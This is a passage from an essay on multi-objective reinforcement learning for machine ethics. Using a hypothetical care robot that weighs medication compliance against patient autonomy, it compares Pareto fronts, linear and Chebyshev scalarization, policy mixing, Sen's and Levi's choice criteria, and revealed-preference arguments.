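Choosing the tolerance is also a moral judgment. On the care-robot menu, a tolerance of 15% lets Persuade stand in for Warn, because 7 points of compliance plus 15% is just over 8. The approximate front is then Insist, Persuade and Leave. At 43%, Persuade can stand in for every other policy, so it is the only one left on the approximate front. Whoever sets the tolerance at 15% has decided that a patient can do without the extra point of compliance that Warn offers, which may be reasonable for a vitamin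 but not for insulin. Applying the same tolerance to every objective is another decision, since a hospital might accept a 10% loss of comfort but not a 10% rise in deaths.

Adding a constant to every score on an objective leaves the exact front unchanged but can change which differences a relative tolerance ignores. If the designer adds 100 to every compliance score, Persuade and Warn go from 7 and 8 points to 107 and 108, a difference of less than 1%. An absolute tolerance, such as one point, is unaffected by the shift but depends on the size of the units. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2024) breaks the search for a front into a series of single-objective problems with constraints, and at each step its method gives an upper bound on the distance to any undiscovered solution. This guarantee is valuable, but someone has to judge whether a given distance is morally small, and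 computing the exact front does not require that judgment.

A small approximate front may exist and still be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that one can be found quickly only if a simpler problem can be solved quickly: given a target for each objective, either produce a solution that meets all the targets or establish that no solution exceeds them all by a factor of 1 + ε. Quick methods exist for shortest paths. None exist for cutting a network in two while minimizing the total weight of the cut links on two separate measures, unless a famous conjecture in computer science, that P differs from NP, is false.

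Approximating the front is easier when the objectives are linear and any blend of two solutions is also a solution. They find that it is then about as tractable as optimizing one objective, provided the number of objectives stays fixed. Reinforcement learning problems can have this structure. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) note in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that the achievable return vectors have the required shape when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent may randomize. In practice, the difficulty is that the number of states and actions can be enormous even when it is finite.

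### What researchers have managed to compute

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) measured how computing time rises as an agent takes on more moral values. Their method starts from a strict priority order, such as safety before comfort before reaching the destination. It computes the policies that are each best under some set of positive linear weights, picks the one that ranks highest under the priority order, and finds weights that would make an ordinary single-reward agent learn that policy. In a small driving task with three values, it chose from 14 policies.

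The timing tests used an artificial grid world with one dimension per objective, in which every move along a dimension counts against the matching objective. They covered two to nine objectives and two to nine positions per dimension, with ten runs of each combination. With seven positions per dimension, computing the set of policies took the following times on a 12-core machine.

| Objectives | States | Average time |
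|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 11.6 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Almost all combinations with more than seven objectives took over ten hours. But much of the increase in computing time comes from the design of the grid, where each new objective also multiplies the number of states by seven. Between four and seven objectives, the total time rose about 3,000-fold, while the time per state rose only about ninefold. Computing time might therefore rise much less for an agent that gained a moral value without facing new situations. However, these times are for a set that can leave out part of the Pareto front, so computing the whole front could take longer.

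Newer methods usually approximate the front. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes exact methods as intractable for high-dimensional problems, and approximate ones as still computationally demanding when there are many objectives. *MO-Playground* (2026) has since shortened the computation by running thousands of simulations at once on graphics processors. It approximates fronts within minutes, 26 to 271 times as fast as older methods on ordinary processors. Its examples include a simulated humanoid robot with six objectives, among them smooth movement and arm swinging.

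*C-MORL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) handles up to nine objectives and reports that earlier methods typically managed two to five. The method first trains a few policies on fixed weights. It then picks policies from thinly covered parts of the front and improves one objective at a time while keeping the others above set thresholds. This avoids trying every set of weights. The number of sets rises quickly with the number of objectives. If weights come in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 sets for two objectives, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten.

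*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for dividing up resources, reports fairly stable performance when the number of objectives quadruples. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test measured the share of resources the agent used, as finding the true front would have taken too much computation. Every allocation in the test that uses all the resources is on the front, so an agent that made the same full allocation whatever the user wanted would get a perfect score.

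Ethics could easily need more objectives than these systems handle. Vamplew and colleagues say in their paper on pluralism that most work considers only two to four. Their example, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, would require ten, and giving each affected person an objective could require far more. They suggest that large numbers of objectives may need fundamentally different methods. One candidate fine-tunes a separate copy of a language model for each objective, so ten values would need only ten copies, and blends the copies when a user asks for a particular tradeoff.

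### Whether a large front gives any guidance

Critics can object that a front this large gives little guidance. Picking one option out of 1,000 takes up to ten yes-or-no questions, since each answer can halve the list. With two objectives and independent scores, the front contains seven or eight options, and three questions are enough to choose one. With ten objectives, it contains about 765, and choosing one can still take ten questions.

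The number of plans left on a Pareto front can be misleading because it doesn't show how many were removed. If the agent in the twenty-step doubling task could also waste the units at any step, it would have 3^20 plans, or about 3.5 billion. The front would exclude every plan with any waste, which is 99.97% of them, but it would still contain the same 1,048,576 plans as before. The agent would have no guidance from the front on who should get the benefits.

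*PA2D-MORL* (Hu and Luo, 2024) trains a robot's policies by looking for changes that benefit every objective at once. The algorithm can make these changes without using anyone's preferences, but when no such change exists, Hu and Luo leave the tradeoff to human users.

Defenders of large fronts can answer that nobody has to read through a list, because a single neural network can take a set of preferences as input and produce a matching policy. The network may be small even if the front is infinite. Kubo and colleagues give this idea a firmer basis. They score a policy mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal on any objective. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each set of positive weights selects exactly one return vector on the front, and that every point on the front has a set of weights that selects it. As long as no weight gets too close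 to zero, a small change in the weights also has only a limited effect on the returns. The proof does not extend to their neural-network version, but on eight benchmark tasks that version had the best average rank among six methods, measured by how much of the range of outcomes its policies dominated.

A network conditioned on preferences addresses the storage problem, but it doesn't help the user decide which plan to choose. The 1,048,576 plans in the doubling task also have a compact description. If the number of units the first objective should get is written in binary, each digit determines which objective gets the units at one step. But the user still has to provide all twenty digits, which amounts to answering the twenty yes-or-no questions needed to select one plan. The network likewise requires the user to supply the preferences that select a plan from the front.

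A shortlist helps more, because a committee could look at ten well-spaced plans, choose the one nearest to what it wants, and compare the plans around it. This works well for two objectives, but with ten objectives the shortlist either becomes very long or needs a tolerance so wide that it hides differences people care about.

Faster computers would not remove this problem, because computing a front and choosing from it are separate tasks. In the grid world with seven objectives, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues needed almost five hours to compute the policies and about seven milliseconds to select one. Selection was quick because they had given the algorithm a complete ranking of the seven values. By contrast, anyone can work out the care robot's front by hand in a minute, but a committee that disagrees about autonomy could still argue for months over whether the robot should persuade or leave.

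## Policies that no set of weights selects

A divided committee might agree to set linear weights and let the robot follow whichever policy scores highest. Among the care robot's options, this procedure can never select Warn, even though Warn is on the Pareto front.

Let w be the weight on compliance and 1 − w the weight on autonomy.

| Policy | Return vector | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | (10, 0) | 10w |
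| Warn | (8, 3) | 3 + 5w |
| Persuade | (7, 7) | 7 |
| Leave | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w |

Warn beats Persuade only if 3 + 5w is more than 7, which requires w to be above 0.8. It beats Insist only if 3 + 5w is more than 10w, which requires w to be below 0.6. Both conditions can't hold at once, so some other policy beats Warn at every value of w. Insist wins when w is above 0.7, Persuade wins between 0.3 and 0.7, and Leave wins below 0.3. Warn comes closest at 0.7, where it scores 6.5 and both Insist and Persuade score 7.

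A policy on the front is supported if it is best under at least one choice of linear weights, and unsupported otherwise. Insist, Persuade and Leave are supported, and Warn is unsupported.

A hospital could easily want Warn. Suppose it requires at least 8 points of compliance and, within that limit, as much autonomy as possible. Only Insist and Warn meet the requirement, and Warn gives the patient more autonomy. But an engineer who adjusts the weights will find that the robot chooses Persuade when the weight on compliance is 0.69 and Insist when it is 0.71. The patient's autonomy drops from 7 to 0, and no weight selects Warn, which would give the patient 3.

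### The shape of the front

On a graph with compliance on the horizontal axis and autonomy on the vertical axis, points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. If the line slides in from the upper right, the first policy it touches has the highest score. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, describes weighted sums as pushing a line against the Pareto front. Warn lies below the straight line that joins Insist to Persuade, so the sliding line reaches one of those two policies before Warn, whatever the weights.

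Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, give a geometric argument that weighted sums reach all parts of a front only when its curve is convex (without dents). They also explain why evenly spaced weights often fail to find evenly spaced points even on a convex front. Suppose better wording raised Warn's score on the care-robot menu to (8, 5). Warn would then be supported, but only compliance weights between about 0.67 and 0.71 would select it. An engineer who tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would find the other three policies and miss Warn.

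Maximizing a weighted sum of objectives can miss good policies, but it never selects a dominated one if every weight is positive. Bouyssou calls this guarantee a "folk theorem" of decision analysis.

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues use the geometric argument against weighted ethical rewards in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. If the best moral compromise lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, no choice of weights will select it. This is a sound objection to weighted sums, but other ways of scoring a return vector can select policies in concave regions.

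### Chebyshev scalarization

The hospital's own rule is one such method. It sets a minimum for compliance and maximizes autonomy subject to that minimum, and it selects Warn. Another is Chebyshev scalarization, the idea behind Kubo and colleagues' score, which ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal:

T(π) = max over i of λᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π))

Here Vᵢ(π) is the policy's return on objective i, λᵢ is the weight on that objective, and z is the reference point, usually the best return that any policy achieves on each objective. The selected policy is the one with the lowest T.

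On the care-robot menu, the reference point is (10, 10), because Insist scores 10 on compliance and Leave scores 10 on autonomy. No single policy achieves both. The method then subtracts each policy's return vector from the reference point, multiplies the shortfalls by the weights, and keeps the larger result. The calculation below uses weights of 0.8 on compliance and 0.2 on autonomy.

| Policy | Shortfalls | Weighted shortfalls | Larger of the two |
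|---|---|---|---|
| Insist | (0, 10) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Warn | (2, 7) | (1.6, 1.4) | 1.6 |
| Persuade | (3, 3) | (2.4, 0.6) | 2.4 |
| Leave | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | 8 |

Warn wins under Chebyshev scalarization. Under linear scalarization with the same weights, Insist would win by 8 to 7, because its perfect compliance would make up for its lack of autonomy. Chebyshev scalarization scores each policy only by its worst weighted shortfall, so a high score on one objective can't compensate for a low score on another. It selects every policy on the front at some compliance weight. As that weight rises from 0 to 1, the robot first leaves, then persuades from about 0.23, warns from 0.7, and insists from about 0.83.

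The same method works on any front. If each weight is inversely proportional to an undominated policy's shortfall on that objective, the policy's weighted shortfalls are all equal. Warn has shortfalls of 2 and 7, so its weights are 7/9 and 2/9. A rival with an equal or lower T can't have a larger shortfall than Warn on either objective. Since nothing dominates Warn, the rival must have the same return vector. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this kind of coverage for reinforcement learning. It adds a tiny amount to the reference point, which also avoids dividing by zero for a policy like Insist that already has the best score on one objective.

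Some weights do not single out one policy. Suppose the robot could also warn rudely, for a score of (8, 2). At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this policy would tie with Warn at 1.6, although Warn dominates it, so designers need a way to break ties. Training is also harder, because T has a kink wherever the largest shortfall switches from one objective to another. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that these kinks slow the gradient methods that train neural networks.

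Researchers still use the method despite this drawback. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, build a weighted Chebyshev score into a standard kind of learning algorithm to explore policies at which no small adjustment improves every objective at once.

The reference point can also make the robot's choice depend on an option it never takes, which a designer may not want. Suppose the robot could also threaten the patient, which scores 12 on compliance and −10 on autonomy. This raises the reference point for compliance from 10 to 12, and with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, the robot switches from persuading to warning. Linear weights would still select Persuade. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the reference point in advance, but then somebody has to decide what counts as ideal compliance.

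The policies that linear weights miss are a good reason to reject linear weights, but not to reject scalarization, because a Chebyshev score is also a single number and it ranks Warn first. Vamplew and co-authors can accept this, since they proposed non-linear rules as the remedy.

### Mixing policies

Defenders of linear weights can reply that the robot has no reason to choose Warn. If the robot insists with probability 1/3 and persuades with probability 2/3, its average compliance is 10/3 + 14/3 = 8, and its average autonomy is 14/3, or about 4.67. This mix dominates Warn, as does any other that insists with a probability between 1/3 and 4/7, including the half-and-half mix.

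Linear weights fail to select Warn for the same reason. A mix's weighted score is the average of its parts' weighted scores, so at least one part scores as high as the mix. This mix always scores at least as high as Warn, and higher if autonomy has any weight, so the same must be true of Insist or Persuade.

Whether linear weights miss any undominated policies thus depends on which policies are available. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines whether a suitable scalarization can compute every undominated policy in a given class. For linear weights, the answer changes when the class includes stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with fixed probabilities.

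Suppose the robot makes one decision and can choose among the five policies with any probabilities. Its possible return vectors then fill a four-sided shape with corners at Insist, Persuade, Leave and Lecture, and Warn lies inside it. The Pareto front is made up of the straight edges from Insist to Persuade and from Persuade to Leave, so it has no dents.

Longer tasks are harder to picture, because an action also affects which situations come next. To handle this, researchers count how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Let μ(s, a) be the frequency with which it takes action a in situation s. The long-run average of objective i is then

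Vᵢ = sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a)

where rᵢ(s, a) is the reward. The frequencies can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each situation as often as it leaves it. If there are finitely many situations and actions, these are finitely many linear conditions, and they enclose a shape with flat sides, called a convex polytope. Since the returns are weighted sums of the frequencies, the possible return vectors also form a convex polytope. In two dimensions, it is a polygon without dents.

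At each corner of the polytope there is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given situation. Li, Ju and Shroff prove this for discounted rewards in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024). (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of an agent's task.) They also show that policies at neighbouring corners of the front differ in only one situation, except in rare coincidences. Their algorithm therefore finds one corner by solving an ordinary single-reward problem, then moves from neighbour to neighbour until it covers the whole front.

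*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) obtains similar results for long-run average costs. Between two neighbouring corners, the agent needs to randomize only in the one situation where the two policies differ, but the right probability depends on how often each policy reaches that situation. Suppose the first policy is in that situation 20% of the time and the second 60%. To get results halfway between those of the two policies, the agent should take the first policy's action there with a probability of 25%.

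Luo and Pappas also prove that mixing at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives is enough to optimize any scalarization, linear or not, that improves whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. The care robot has two objectives, so it never needs to mix more than two policies. When mixing is allowed, the Chebyshev weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that selected Warn instead select a mix in which the robot insists on about 47% of visits, with averages of about (8.4, 3.7).

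### Recovering the front with weights

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove that the set of achievable return vectors is convex for stochastic policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current situation. Researchers had described this set as irregular for more than a decade. Because it is convex, every return vector on the front is best under some choice of non-negative linear weights. They conclude that linear scalarization is not what prevents algorithms from finding the whole front.

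A policy can be hard to select with weights even if some weights make it best. At a compliance weight of exactly 0.7, Insist and Persuade both score 7, and so does every mix of them. At 0.699 the robot should always persuade, and at 0.701 it should always insist. The hospital can't use weights to select the mix that insists one time in three, because the only weight that makes that mix best makes every other mix equally good.

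Lu and colleagues warn that this problem is general. Almost all weights select corners, and the weights that select points in between cannot be used in practice, because the slightest error in them leads back to a corner. Even with exactly the right weights, an algorithm may return any policy on the same face of the polytope. Most learning algorithms also favour deterministic policies, since a problem with one reward always has a deterministic solution. As a result, they leave out nearly all of the front.

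Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward. Suppose the care robot's bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of its choice, a standard measure of unpredictability. The robot then insists on about a third of visits at a compliance weight of 0.693, half at 0.7 and two-thirds at 0.707. Each mix now has its own weight, although the weights are very close together. The bonus also makes the robot occasionally do something else, such as warning the patient on about 0.3% of visits. In tests on simulated robots, the method that Lu and colleagues built on this idea gave more consistent results across repeated training runs than other methods based on linear weights.

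Qiu and colleagues recommend Chebyshev scalarization for the same reason, even when mixing is allowed and the front has no dents. Linear weights can't distinguish between points along a flat edge, but different Chebyshev weights select different points there, so a user can ask for a particular mix.

It is less clear how this applies to language models, which developers train for several objectives at once. Chen and colleagues give helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as examples, and warn that linear weights find only the endpoints of a front that curves inwards. A language model normally picks each word at random from a distribution it has computed. If it could learn any such distribution, it could imitate choosing between two other models by coin flip, and its front for average scores would not curve inwards. A real network has a limited size, and its training may stop at a mediocre solution,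 so the theorem does not guarantee this in practice. The general warning about curved fronts does not show that language models have them either.

Researchers could test for dents in the Pareto front by training one model on each of two objectives and a third on a weighted sum of them. If the third does worse on both objectives than some random mix of the first two, either it lies in a dent or its training failed to reach the front. More training could help distinguish the two. Without such a comparison, a language model's failure to reach some tradeoff is weak evidence against linear weights, because the instability that Lu and colleagues describe could also explain it.

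### Moral objections to mixing

The mix that insists one time in three leaves a third of patients with no autonomy, while Warn gives every patient 3 points, so the mix may be worse than Warn under ESR.

*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies Pareto optimality to whole distributions of returns, as Röpke and colleagues do, and describes this as particularly important in applications such as self-driving cars. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain) maximizes ESR scores with an agent that takes into account the time and its accumulated rewards.

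A defender of mixing can ask what the patient would choose before the coin is tossed. A patient who gives both objectives equal linear weight would value the mix at 6.33 and Warn at 5.5, and so would have reason to accept the gamble. But a patient who regards a visit without any autonomy as unacceptable would refuse it. And the patient whom the robot then pressures doesn't benefit from the autonomy that other patients had.

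People accept lotteries in some moral decisions, but the comparison with a kidney lottery gives little support to mixing here. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a coin toss gives each a fair chance, and one of them must go without a kidney no matter what the doctors do. The care robot faces no such scarcity. It doesn't have to deny any patient all autonomy, because Warn and Persuade both leave every patient some.

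Mixing also makes the robot's conduct harder to predict. Two patients in identical circumstances could get different treatment by chance, and the hospital couldn't tell either of them what to expect. A fixed schedule would solve part of this problem for a patient the robot visits every day. The robot could insist every third day and persuade on the others, which gives the same averages without randomizing. But the patient still has no autonomy on the days when the robot insists, and a schedule can't help someone who gets only one visit.

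If the hospital rules out mixing for any of these reasons, Warn returns to the front, and again no linear weights select it. Chebyshev scalarization still can, and Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds for deterministic policies in general. However, their learning algorithms rely on mixing, and they leave open how to design efficient ones for deterministic policies.

The reply from mixing therefore works well for a reservoir that releases water every day for years, where a good week can make up for a bad one. It is much weaker in medicine, where a patient may have only one visit.

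### Undominated options and best options

Philosophers have disagreed over whether it is reasonable to choose something like Warn. In the 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice*, Amartya Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. If dominance is the only ranking, the care-robot menu has no optimal policy, but all four policies on the front are maximal. Sen argues that reasoning about what to do can properly end with a maximal option, even if nobody has shown it to be the best, so on his view a robot that warns has not made a mistake.

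The philosopher Isaac Levi sets a stricter test in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) for agents who regard several ways of valuing their options as permissible. An option is admissible for such an agent only if at least one permissible valuation ranks it best. If the permissible valuations are linear weights, Warn fails because, whatever the weights are, at least one rival beats it. Insist beats it only above 0.6 and Persuade only below 0.8, so no single rival beats it under all weights.

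Levi's own example is a choice between two gambles and doing nothing. The first gamble wins $55 if a certain hypothesis is true and loses $45 otherwise. The second has the same payoffs reversed. Doing nothing pays zero. If the hypothesis has probability x, the expected payoffs of the gambles are 100x − 45 and 55 − 100x, which add up to $10. At least one gamble is therefore worth $5 or more, so doing nothing is never best. But doing nothing is better than the first gamble when x is below 0.45 and better than the second when x is above 0.55, so it is maximal if the agent has no idea what x is.

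Levi then changes the payoffs to a win of $45 and a loss of $55. The gambles' expected payoffs now add up to −$10, and doing nothing is best whenever x is between 0.45 and 0.55. Comparing the options only in pairs doesn't reveal this difference, because in both versions neither option in any pair is better under every probability. Levi therefore objects that Sen's test ignores relevant information. Levi also stresses in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that pairwise comparisons are not always enough to evaluate a choice. The care robot's Warn policy shows the same pattern. It is unsupported at (8, 3) and supported at (8, 5), but in both cases it neither dominates Insist, Persuade or Leave nor is worse than any of them on both objectives.

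The tests agree if every mix of the available options is also available. Levi credits this observation to Peter Walley, a statistician who accepts maximal options. On the care-robot menu, adding the mixes makes Warn fail both tests, because a mix now dominates it. Levi replies that such menus are the exception. If they were the rule, nobody could face a choice between exactly two options, since every mix of the two would also be on offer.

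The tests also agree if every complete ranking consistent with the shared preferences counts as permissible. For the care robot, this means allowing every ranking that places each policy above those it dominates, including rankings from Chebyshev scores. At least one of the allowed rankings puts Warn first. Levi rejects this solution because it discards the information in the original valuations about how much better one option is than another.

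Two committee members disagree about how much weight to give compliance. One gives it a weight of 0.9 and ranks Insist first, Warn second and Persuade third. The other gives it 0.5 and ranks Persuade first, Warn second, and Insist and Leave joint last. Both rank Warn second, so they might reasonably settle on it as a compromise. But if they average their scores, Insist and Persuade get 7 each and Warn gets 6.5. Levi's test excludes Warn because it doesn't come first under either member's weights or any weights in between. For Sen, Warn can remain a reasonable choice as long as the committee has no agreed ranking that places another policy above it.

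## Whether choosing one policy implies a utility function

If the divided committee settles on Warn, the robot will warn its patients, although nobody has agreed how much autonomy is worth. A critic can reply that the robot's conduct has answered the question anyway. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot has to act.
2. Whatever it does takes one point on the Pareto front and gives up the others.
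3. An observer can describe any such choice as maximizing some function.
4. So the robot has a utility function after all.

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman note in their work on moral uncertainty that multi-objective learning does not settle which policy to deploy, so defenders of Pareto fronts need a reply.

### Doing nothing and asking a human

If a robot stands still because it can't rank its options, its inaction affects the patient, so standing still is also a policy with its own return vector. Here it would amount to Leave, with full autonomy and no compliance. Engineers may have good reasons to make inaction the default, but it is still one of the available tradeoffs, and an extreme one for a patient who needs insulin.

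Asking a human to choose is more promising. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley) describes an agent that learns every policy that could be best and lets a person select one. If a nurse selects the policy, the robot never weighs compliance against autonomy. The first premise is then true of the nurse and the robot together, but the nurse makes the tradeoff.

The robot still needs a rule about when to ask. Suppose the patient misses a dose while the robot waits for the nurse, which lowers compliance by one point. If the nurse then chooses Persuade, the result is (6, 7), and the robot would have done better to persuade at once. Asking is worth the delay only if the robot would otherwise be likely to do something the nurse would reject, and if avoiding that matters more than the missed dose. A designer who makes the robot always ask has made this judgment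 for it.

The second premise is true but implies little, because giving up a policy means only that the robot did not follow it. If an engineer trains a robot to persuade and nobody thinks of warning, the robot gives up Warn in this sense without comparing it with anything.

### Functions that fit any choice

The third premise is easy to satisfy. If the policy the robot follows scores 1 and every other policy scores 0, the robot maximizes the score. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does the same with rewards, giving +1 for each action that matches the desired policy and −1 for any other. This works for every deterministic policy that responds only to the current situation. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the problem of expressing a task "rather trivial" when it only requires making one such policy optimal.

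A function of this kind can rank Lecture first as easily as Warn, even though two other policies dominate Lecture. *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, has the same weakness in one of its definitions, which counts a policy as undominated if it is best under at least one utility function of any kind. Taken literally, this makes every policy undominated, because all policies tie for best under a function that scores them equally.

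The critic can restrict the functions to those that rise whenever one objective improves and none gets worse, which rules out Lecture. On a finite menu, though, the policies that maximize some such function are exactly those on the Pareto front. Proving that Warn maximizes one therefore shows only that no other policy dominates Warn, which its defenders already believed.

An ordinary reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can't always single out a random policy. Skalse and Abate's example is an agent that should play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. An ordinary reward can make all three moves equally good, but then an agent that always plays rock does just as well. A function that scores whole policies can single out the even mix by giving it 1 and every other policy 0. The third premise therefore holds only if the critic may use functions of whole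 policies.

A utility function doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists, either. Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors describe an agent that takes one action with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, for average returns of (p, 1 − p). Its utility is 1 divided by the gap between the two returns, or zero if they are equal. The utility is 5 at p = 0.4 and 50 at p = 0.49, and it keeps rising as p approaches one half, but at exactly one half it is zero. Every policy therefore has a better alternative. The researchers prove that a best policy does exist for a given starting situation if the utility function is continuous and the problem is finite.

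### Weights that a choice reveals

A more informative claim is that the robot's choice shows how much it values each objective. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed a similar idea about consumers in 1938, which became the theory of revealed preference. It let economists study what people buy instead of speculating about their minds.

If linear weights explain the choice of Persuade, the weight on compliance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so a point of autonomy is worth between 3/7 and 7/3 points of compliance. This range can be useful for checking whether a choice matches the chooser's stated priorities. If a manager says that autonomy matters four times as much as compliance, those weights favour Leave, so approving a robot that persuades is a mistake by the manager's own standard.

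The range depends on the alternatives. If the robot could only insist or persuade, choosing Persuade would show that the weight on compliance is at most 0.7, and even a robot that put all its weight on autonomy would make that choice. Suppose instead that the robot could also remind the patient of an earlier promise to take the medicine, for a score of (9, 6). Choosing Persuade would then narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.33.

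No set of linear weights ranks Warn first, so choosing Warn does not reveal one. The claim that every act reveals a set of weights is therefore false.

The choice can still be sensible, for example if each of the first three points of autonomy is worth three points of compliance, because they protect the patient from outright coercion, and each later point is worth only 0.1. Warn then scores 17, Persuade 16.4, Insist 10 and Leave 9.7. Chebyshev scalarization can also select Warn, so an observer can infer weights from the choice only after assuming what kind of function produced it.

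### Whether the function guides the robot

Five robots could all choose to persuade the patient for different reasons. The first maximizes the sum of the two scores, the second maximizes the lower score, and the third maximizes their product. The fourth does whatever the patient has asked for, and the fifth chooses by rolling a die. An observer who sees only this choice can attribute a compliance weight of 0.5 to all five, but only the first robot uses that weight.

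The robots act differently once the options change. If Remind becomes available at (9, 6), the robots that use the sum and the product switch to it, while the robot that maximizes the lower score keeps persuading. The fourth robot waits for the patient's request, and the fifth may do anything. Engineers can also inspect a robot's program, which gives them evidence that an economist watching a shopper doesn't have.

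The robot's mistaken beliefs can also mislead an observer. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued against revealed preference theory on the grounds that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose the robot gives both objectives equal weight but wrongly estimates Persuade at (7, 2). It then scores Warn at 5.5, Insist and Leave at 5, and Persuade at 4.5, so it warns. Someone who knows the true scores would wrongly conclude that the robot can't be using linear weights.

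Sen raises a different objection, that preferences can seem to depend on what else is on offer. A polite guest may take an apple from a basket of two but leave the last one. Similarly, a robot could get as much compliance as possible without ever using the most forceful method available. On the care-robot menu, it rules out Insist and chooses Warn. If the hospital removes Insist, Warn becomes the most forceful method, so the robot chooses Persuade. A function of the return vector alone would have to rank Warn above Persuade in the first case and below it in the second. A function that also takes the menu as an input could fit both choices, but it could also fit any other pattern of choices.

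A utility function also ranks pairs of options that the robot may never have compared. Choosing Persuade doesn't show whether Insist is better than Leave, but any utility function ranks one above the other or makes them equal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) makes this point about reward functions, which rule out incomparable values whether or not the designer means them to. The paper cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass.

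Two incomparable options are not equal. If Insist and Leave were exactly equal, raising Insist's compliance from 10 to 10.1 would make it better than Leave. But someone who can't compare coercion with neglect has no reason to accept that an extra tenth of a point makes Insist better.

The argument therefore proves that some utility function fits the robot's choice, but not that the robot used that function to choose. Still, a hospital that deploys Warn instead of Persuade gives up four points of autonomy for one point of compliance, and it owes patients a justification for that trade however it made the decision.

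### Rules that state no weights

A designer might try to avoid weights by using a rule without explicit ones. Maximin, for example, chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest. Other rules multiply the scores, or set a minimum for one objective and maximize the other. The table gives each rule's choice and winning score on the care-robot menu, before and after dividing every compliance score by ten.

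| Rule | Original units | Compliance divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | Persuade (14) | Leave (10) |
| Maximin | Persuade (7) | Warn (0.8) |
| Highest product | Persuade (49) | Persuade (4.9) |
| Most compliance with autonomy of at least 3 | Warn (8) | Warn (0.8) |

The Pareto front is the same in both columns. Maximin changes its choice because it compares a compliance score directly with an autonomy score, which makes sense only if a point of one corresponds to a point of the other. The choice of units therefore weights the two objectives. After the change of units, Persuade has 0.7 points of compliance and Warn has 0.8. Compliance is now the lower score for both, so maximin chooses Warn for its extra 0.1 points of compliance, even though Persuade has four more points of autonomy.

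Changing the units does not affect which option has the highest product, because dividing every compliance score by ten divides every product by ten. But moving the zero point can. If the designer adds 20 to every compliance score, Persuade's product is 27 × 7 = 189 and Leave's is 20 × 10 = 200, so Leave wins. In bargaining theory, the natural zero for this rule is what each side gets if negotiations fail. It is less obvious what zero autonomy means, or who should decide. The product also has a built-in exchange rate, since doubling one score exactly makes up for halving the other.

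The threshold rule needs no common unit, which makes it attractive when two values have nothing in common. If someone rescales autonomy, they can rescale the threshold to match. But the choice of 3 as the minimum affects which policy the rule selects, just as a weight would. With no minimum, the rule selects Insist. It selects Warn for any minimum above 0 and up to 3, Persuade above 3 and up to 7, and Leave above 7. A committee that can't agree on weights may find minimums easier to discuss, because a minimum can express a right, but it will still be choosing between the same four policies.

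Choosing at random is the most direct way to avoid ranking the options, but it performs badly here. A robot that follows each of the four policies on the front with equal probability averages 6.25 points of compliance and 5 of autonomy. Persuade, at (7, 7), dominates this mix, so a robot that picks only undominated policies can still get dominated results on average. The designer also has to set the odds, and even equal odds depend on how the designer counts the policies, since listing two versions of Insist would make insisting more likely.

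### Absolute priority for one value

Under a lexicographic rule, one objective has absolute priority and the next matters only to break ties. When autonomy comes first, the robot chooses Leave, even if Persuade would yield a thousand points of compliance. No exchange rate between the two values describes this rule, so it is the best candidate for choosing without a utility function.

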